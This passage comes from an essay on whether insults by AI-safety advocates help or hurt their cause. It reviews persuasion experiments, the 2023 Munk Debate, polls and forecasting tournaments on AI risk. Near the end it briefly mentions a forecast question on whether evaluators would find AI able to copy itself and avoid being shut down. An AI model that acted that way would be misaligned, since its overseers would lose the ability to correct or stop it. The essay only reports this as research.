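Harsh language might also help the safety movement without helping the people who use it. The more extreme part of a movement, which sociologists call its *radical flank*, could make the moderates look reasonable by comparison or make the whole movement look unreasonable. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both ideas in two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one on animal rights and one on climate. In both experiments, the presence of a radical faction increased support for a moderate one in the same movement.

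In the safety movement, Miller might make Soares look moderate, because a politician who has just read that AI developers are traitors to their species may be more receptive to someone who only wants to ban superintelligence. But the experiments measured support for the moderates, so they don't show that the radicals become popular or that a movement gains overall.

The moderates' advantage also depends on people telling the factions apart, and critics of the safety movement have a strong incentive to blur the difference. PauseAI faced this problem after the attack on Altman's home. The comparison also helps only the more polite advocates, so Soares might benefit from Miller's condemnations, but not if he started writing like Miller.

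### Why the experiments disagree

Some of these results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers measured different things. Barnes and colleagues asked whether people believed a claim, Frimer and Skitka asked about approval of a politician, and Chu and colleagues asked about both a doctor and a policy. A reader can think the doctor is unpleasant and the policy is right. How much the students liked the doctor had no detectable effect on whether they supported the policies.

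The attacks also differ. "Dr Martinez has been a paid consultant for the manufacturer" alleges bias without being rude, and this kind of attack lowered belief in a claim. "Really dumb" is an insult that gives no new information, and this kind lowered trust in the person who used it. An advocate who calmly mentions an investor's shares might therefore weaken belief in the investor's claims without losing much trust. These results don't show what would happen if the advocate called the same investor a greedy sociopath.

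*Incivility Does Not Exist* reports that people disagree about what counts as uncivil, and that whether they punish a candidate for incivility depends partly on how uncivil they think the behaviour was. They see the same behaviour as more aggressive when the candidate is known for aggression or the campaign is already nasty. People with populist beliefs or authoritarian tendencies tend to see less incivility. So an insult that shocks a university lecturer may seem like plain speaking to someone else, and an experiment on students may not predict how voters react.

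The disagreement between the studies of science blogs is harder to explain, since the methods and some of the researchers were the same. The subject may matter, because only the earlier pair included nuclear energy. Chance is also a plausible explanation, because with 229 people split into two roughly equal groups, an effect smaller than about 0.37 standard deviations will often go undetected, and the effects of tone may well be smaller than that.

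Frimer and Skitka's finding about loyal supporters is also hard to reconcile with the finding that people prefer an aggressive writer who shares their view. Voters may expect more dignity from a politician than from a blogger. Advocates fall between the two, since Soares meets members of Congress and Mowshowitz writes a newsletter.

### The Munk Debate

Little of the evidence is about AI. The most famous example is a debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Tegmark argued for the motion, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed, and 92% said they might change their minds.

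The safety side lost a little ground. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a three-point swing and names the sceptics as the winners, which implies a final vote of about 64% to 36%. A figure of 61% circulated before the organisers published the full count. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected votes by email. A commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* wondered whether the change was within the margin of error, especially if many people never sent a second vote.

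Munk Debates (2023) also said that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but more people could have switched in both directions and produced the same swing. If 9% of each side had switched, the safety side would have lost about 6 points and gained about 3. Both teams would have been equally persuasive, and the safety side would have lost ground only because it started with twice as many supporters.

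Even a large swing in the vote would have been weak evidence about the effect of harsh language. Bengio and Tegmark were polite throughout and lost the debate, while Mitchell called their concerns "ungrounded speculation". One viewer suggested that Mitchell's dismissiveness made LeCun look moderate, much like the radical flank effect. Another thought Tegmark argued badly and annoyed people by repeatedly asking for probabilities. One debate with four speakers isn't enough to tell whether either explanation is right.

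### Which safety messages work

For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* (2022), Vael Gates and Collin Burns had 28 machine-learning researchers, the people advocates would most like to convince, read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers, chosen at random from authors at three big conferences, rated how much they liked each one, agreed with it and learned from it. They preferred technical pieces by people in their own field. Their favourite was Jacob Steinhardt's "More is Different for AI", while pieces by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, which effective altruists tend to admire, came near the bottom.

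Researchers often complained that the materials were too philosophical or speculative, dwelt on fears or existential risk, and lacked empirical evidence. The founders of Mechanize made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book three years later. An optimist who makes this complaint isn't necessarily making excuses, since researchers who aren't known as optimists make it too.

The study was a small pilot, and it didn't test insults. The same people went through all eight pieces in a set order, so an early piece could have affected how they rated a later one. Gates's own talk was one of the eight and came second overall, perhaps partly because participants were being polite. A reader of the study noticed that the popular pieces were less direct about extinction, and asked how much each one had changed people's views. Gates and Burns hadn't measured that, and people can enjoy a piece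 because it doesn't challenge them much.

Gates also interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks. In a follow-up five or six months later, 51% reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This is encouraging for advocates who talk to people in the field, but people can misjudge what changed their minds, and Gates did not conduct rude interviews for comparison.

A more recent study tested an especially blunt message. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after the event and matched the answers of 89 of the roughly 180 who came. Those 89 were asked to assume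 that companies would go ahead largely unimpeded. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Newcomers moved most:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
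| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing about the arguments before. The bottom row covers just two people who changed their minds, so it doesn't show that experts find Soares unconvincing. The newcomers' result is better evidence, and it supports his claim that advocates can plainly predict extinction without driving everyone away.

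But the audience weren't typical newcomers, since they had chosen to spend an evening on a talk with an alarming title and their median estimate was already 50% before Soares spoke. AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to one version of the question in a 2023 survey. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits.

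The event also tested how people responded to a prediction, not a label, so it gives no reason to think the newcomers would have moved more or less if Soares had called AI developers evil.

### Public opinion

Most Americans now share at least some of the advocates' worries. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64% of US adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% think it is developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data cites that poll in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), which finds this pattern in all five surveys it compares.

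The rise in concern in the polls doesn't show that harsh language like Miller's helped, or even that it did little harm. AI had become far more capable, and people had seen it affect their own work and their children's schools. Many had also come across warnings about it, such as Coxon's resignation posts. Few of the people polled can have read Miller's comment on LessWrong. If events raised concern by 20 points and insults lowered it by 5, concern would still rise by 15, and advocates who looked only at the total would think the insults were harmless.

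Concern about extinction also isn't new. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. We can't compare that 70% with Quinnipiac's 73% and conclude that nothing changed, because agreeing that something should be a priority isn't the same as worrying about it. Results also depend a lot on who is asked, since only about 40% of the Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey agreed with the same statement.

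The polls also measure opinions of AI rather than of the people arguing about it. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still dislike safety advocates. To find out how harsh language has affected the movement's reputation, a pollster would have to ask the same people, over several years, whether they trust the advocates and what they have heard the advocates say.

### An experiment that would settle it

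A better method would be to vary the insult and keep everything else the same. Researchers could start with a real claim by an optimistic investor, such as that companies will find and fix dangerous faults before anyone gets hurt. They could then write a short reply from a safety advocate and give people one of four versions at random:

1. a reply about something unrelated;
2. an argument against the claim;
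3. a label, such as "suicidal" or "greedy", with no argument;
4. the same argument and the same label.

Comparing the second and fourth versions shows how the label changes the effect of an argument. If the argument alone raises support for regulation by 5 points and the argument with the label raises it by 3, the label has reduced the gain by 2 points. The third version shows whether the label persuades people on its own. A fifth version could replace the label with a plain statement of what the investor owns, to separate the effect of disclosing the investment from the effect of the name-calling.

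The researchers would need to run this separately on people who admire the investor, people with no firm view, and people who already support the safety movement. Staff at AI companies could stand in for the investor, since labels such as Miller's are aimed at them too. The researchers should ask everyone how dangerous they think AI is, which policies they support, what they think of the investor, and whether they would read anything else by the advocate. They should repeat the questions a month later, because people may remember an insult better than the argument that came with it.

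These experiments would need many participants. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions, the number of people in each group must be roughly 16 divided by the square of the effect size. An effect of 0.4, about what Barnes and colleagues found for conflicts of interest, takes 100 people per group. An effect of 0.1 takes 1,600, so testing four versions on three audiences would take 19,200 people. That would be expensive for a university department, though it would cost far less than Public First spent on one congressional primary.

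The same researchers should also run the experiment in reverse, with an optimist answering a safety advocate and calling her a cultist. If each side's supporters forgive the insult only when their own speaker uses it, advocates can't rely on their supporters to tell them when they have gone too far. In some versions, the person attacked should be able to reply, as people usually do in public quarrels, because an insult that seems effective on its own may be much less effective after a calm answer.

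## Has it made the debate worse?

An insult could win votes for AI regulation and still damage the debate, for instance if the people who know most about AI stopped talking to each other. Politeness is a poor measure of a debate, because people can be polite and learn nothing. Three other signs are easier to check:

1. Each side can state the other's view in words the other side accepts.
2. The two sides narrow their disagreement to points that evidence could settle.
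3. Informed people stay in the conversation.

The exchanges since 2022 have been mixed. Mowshowitz rewrote a passage after Hanson said it misdescribed his view. But Mowshowitz's summary of Verdon's beliefs stood for two months before a footnote corrected part of it. Barak talked to people who wanted to stigmatise him, though he said their comments made him less inclined to talk to them.

Nobody seems to have scored a large sample of exchanges in this way, so we can't measure directly whether the debate has got worse. But researchers have studied how hostility damages other debates, and two forecasting projects show what happens when people argue about AI with little hostility.

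### What people share

Social media gives people a reason to talk about their opponents. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2,730,215 tweets and Facebook posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted words that referred to the other political side, such as a politician's name or "left-wing", and controlled for factors such as the account's follower count. Each such word was associated with 67% higher odds that people would share the post.

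Readers also rewarded mockery. In news outlets' Facebook posts, each additional word about the other side was associated with about 2.9 times as many "haha" reactions for liberal outlets and 2.5 times as many for conservative ones. One of the most popular conservative tweets read, "Every American needs to see Joe Biden's latest brain freeze."

If arguments about AI work the same way, an advocate who calls Andreessen greedy will reach more people than one who explains the problems with gradient descent. Many readers will then know the optimists mainly through attacks on them and struggle to describe what optimists believe. Mowshowitz's heading about Jezos, for example, was easier to share than the footnote.

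However, Rathje and his co-authors counted mentions of opponents, so fair criticism of a named senator counted as much as an insult. Politicians may also mention their opponents most when there is dramatic news, which people would have shared anyway. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues acknowledge in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (2025) that most research on this subject is correlational and leaves it unclear why such posts do well.

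### What people think drives the other side

Hostility can also make people misjudge why their opponents act as they do. Waytz, Young and Ginges ran five studies with 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians for *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (2014). People tended to attribute their own side's aggression to love for their group and the other side's to hatred. Because opposing groups both did this, at least some of them were wrong about the other side's motives.

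People who argue about AI make similar claims. Andreessen accused "our elites" of wanting more suffering and death, and Mowshowitz said Verdon would consider human extinction good. These mistakes make it harder to narrow a disagreement. If you believe someone wants humanity to end, you have no reason to show them evidence that AI is dangerous, because the danger wouldn't deter them.

The comparison only partly fits. Advocates usually accuse investors of greed, not hatred, and Waytz and his co-authors didn't study arguments about AI. Their most hopeful result is that the bias shrank when people could earn money by judging the other side accurately (abstract, reprinted in MindBlog 2014). Some participants may have just given the answer they thought would earn them money. But if the result is sound, people can understand their opponents better when they have a reason to try, though on social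 media they have more reason to attack.

### From opinions to camps

*Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), by Luke Thorburn and others, describes how people's positions can become part of their identities. It covers a related dispute, between the AI ethics and AI safety communities. Thorburn and his co-authors call the stereotypes of the two sides "Ethics" and "Alignment", and advise readers who are short of time to skip the descriptions of these stereotypes and read the section debunking them.

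Both groups have grievances about language. Some on the Alignment side have dismissed the other group's concerns as dumb, while some on the Ethics side have called fear of extinction a fetish or a pseudo-religion. To protect individuals, Thorburn and his co-authors withheld some of their references, including the one for "dumb", so readers can't check who used the word or in what context.

Their main worry is *sorting*, where people's answers to separate questions start to line up with their group. Whether AI could cause extinction, whether it will soon do most paid work, and whether companies profit from talk of extinction are different questions, and a sensible person could answer yes to any one and no to the others. But once two camps have formed, a person with mixed answers looks unreliable to both. The groups then lose what Thorburn and his co-authors call "surprising validators", people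 who can make one side understandable to the other. Barak could do this in the argument over extinction, but under Miller's plan, advocates would have shunned him.

The paper bases this warning on research into political conflict and doesn't measure sorting among people who work on AI. It also gives a secondhand account of Alignment people attending Ethics conferences and asking people very directly why they dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI. The questioners may have thought this was normal conversation, but the people they questioned felt interrogated. So an advocate can drive an informed person away without using any labels. Safety advocates have had worse treatment themselves. One person cited in the paper says that anyone who raised the danger could expect to be "mocked and treated like a crazy person", with consequences for their career.

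### A warning from the safety side

After Verdon's debate with Leahy, the commenter who asked advocates to correct bad arguments against their opponents also worried that a "culture-war-like" conflict with e/acc was slowly taking hold "on our end as well", mostly on Twitter. The commenter thought it could damage the safety community's judgement and perhaps future AI policy. The community had largely avoided earlier political quarrels by not responding to provocation, but this one was harder to ignore because members cared about the subject and about what outsiders thought of it.

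Someone replied that advocates should avoid Twitter and stay calm, citing the film *Don't Look Up*, in which a scientist loses her temper on television while trying to warn the public. Another reader slightly downvoted the reply for treating fiction as evidence, although its conclusion might be true. That reader was doing what the first commenter had asked for, which suggests the damage on that forum was limited. The original warning is one person's impression, but that person cared about the safety community, so it isn't just an opponent's complaint.

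### Talking past each other politely

People can argue badly without insulting anyone. Steven Byrnes, who agreed with Bengio and Tegmark about the danger, listed five ways the speakers at the Munk Debate talked past each other. The debate barely moved the audience's vote, and his list helps explain why it frustrated even people who knew the subject.

LeCun said there was no existential risk because engineers would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark said that people had to admit the risk to solve it. Byrnes compared this disagreement to two views of fire. An outside observer may say that fires rarely spread through modern cities, but a fire chief thinks about such fires constantly because preventing them is the job. The two could agree on every fact about fires and still give opposite answers when asked whether fire is a threat.

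All four speakers also drifted from whether AI is a threat to when it might become one and whether today's language models would lead there, neither of which was in the motion. Byrnes pointed out that everyone would call a giant meteor a threat even if it were due in 2123. The speakers drifted into policy too, although a person can think alcoholism is a serious problem without wanting to bring back Prohibition. Byrnes thought the risk from AI was very large but was mildly against a ban on large training runs.

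Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts people from misinformation and bias. Byrnes objected that this assumes the risk is tiny, which was the point under debate. He also complained that both sides chose arguments partly for what they implied about who the good people were. Most of these moves are deflections, but only the last has much to do with hostility.

Byrnes then tried to narrow the disagreement. LeCun believes he knows, in outline, how to build a human-level AI that stays obedient. Byrnes had technical reasons to think LeCun's design would produce an AI with its own goals and no concern for people. If LeCun accepted that, he would have to give up his argument that good people's AIs will stop bad people's AIs, because nobody would have a good AI. With Mitchell, Byrnes would have started by asking whether anyone should be more than 99% sure that dangerous AI is over 30 years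 away. Discussing either question would have been more useful than debating the motion for longer.

### A tournament with few insults

To find out whether insults keep the two sides apart, we can look at people who argued with few insults. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were specialists in dangers such as AI and nuclear war, and the others were *superforecasters*, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions. They shared their reasoning and could earn money by persuading each other.

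The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that few participants changed their minds. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, even after months of civil discussion, the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was.

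The discussion was civil, but many people still left it. A reader of the announcement noted that 51% of the specialists and 19% of the superforecasters had dropped out. Participants said that taking part took a lot of time and that replies were slow. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast, then often waiting over a week for feedback. Another wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness". If so, camps can form even among people whom researchers have put into teams.

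The tournament began weeks after Verdon introduced e/acc and ended before LeCun's argument with Yudkowsky and before either of Andreessen's essays. Those later quarrels can't have caused a disagreement that already existed, though people had been rude about AI before 2022.

### Eight weeks of trying to agree

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive project. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that they recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other group, where they summarised each other's views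 and looked for questions that might change their minds. Moderators attended most of the calls and stepped in a few times when the online discussion turned combative.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
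| Worried | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because worried participants lowered their estimates. Six of the 11 did so and none raised theirs. But three of the six credited their greater hope about the response of governments or the public, rather than the sceptics' arguments. That response was changing quickly after the release of GPT-4.

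Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result either. At the end, both groups listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists largely matched. For example, the worried participants correctly reported that sceptics think killing everyone is very hard, that extinction would require many things to go wrong, and that the case for extinction risk lacks real examples. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics left out their opponents' point that survival also requires many things to go right.

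The participants weren't perfectly civil. One sceptic, summarising the best arguments for worrying, wrote that the sceptics had failed to answer one of them, "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding". But seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 worried participants said they were satisfied with the other group, and four participants overall said they were dissatisfied.

### What they still disagreed about

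Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The typical worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the typical sceptic expected this in 2450. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

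These differences stemmed from the groups' starting points. The sceptics began from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the worried participants began from the fact that other species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived. This is consistent with Koçak and colleagues' finding that disagreements in podcast interviews most often stemmed from differing beliefs about cause and effect.

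The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for questions that events by 2030 might settle, and collected forecasts on the 33 most promising. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics will worry more if the answer is yes, and the worried participants will worry less if it is no, but the researchers expected the answer to narrow a typical gap between the two sides only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

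Much of this apparent stubbornness is arithmetic. Your estimate today should equal the average of the estimates you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each one. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of it rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. If he thought the chance was greater, he should raise his estimate now. Two consistent people with very different estimates will usually need a lot of surprising evidence before they agree.

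Some of that evidence now exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked forecasts on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. But across all 38 questions, forecasters' accuracy had no significant relationship with their estimates of long-term risk. The sceptics' underestimates of AI progress therefore don't settle whether AI will kill anyone.

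### What civility can and can't fix

These projects make it unlikely that insults are the main cause of the impasse. If they were, removing most of the insults should have moved the sceptics' estimates further than from 0.10% to 0.12%. The evidence is limited, since the collaboration involved only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, and there was no similar group that argued rudely to compare them with. Earlier hostility may also have hardened some participants' views before they arrived. The sceptics were also less like Andreessen than their estimates suggest. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and they weren't a group of venture capitalists with fortunes in AI.

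But a debate can improve without anyone changing sides. The collaborators could describe each other's views, and they produced a list of questions with dates on them. Scientists who work with their opponents report similar benefits. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said the work had changed beliefs, 24% said it hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some had learned when their own idea held and when their opponent's did.

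The institute got these results by doing things people seldom do on Twitter. It paid participants, had them talk in private, made them begin with a number, and asked them to summarise before they argued. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said that policy debates about AI rest on people's forecasts, but that it is hard to find anyone who states the belief they are starting from.

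Readers' responses to the results showed how easily people return to questioning motives. One reader argued that if a long argument fails to move skilled forecasters, its supporters should doubt it, which is reasonable. He then suggested that safety advocates might be biased because, if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. Another reader had already explained the length of the arguments without assuming bias. He said that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it will happen, while a sceptic can point out that it never has, so the worried side will have longer arguments.

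Most of the institute's methods would be easy to copy. Before publishing a criticism, an advocate could summarize the optimist's position in two sentences and ask him whether he accepts the summary. They could exchange estimates and each name something that would change their mind by a certain date. Pinker turned down a public debate with Alexander, but he would have much less reason to refuse a private call with a moderator and a list of predictions.
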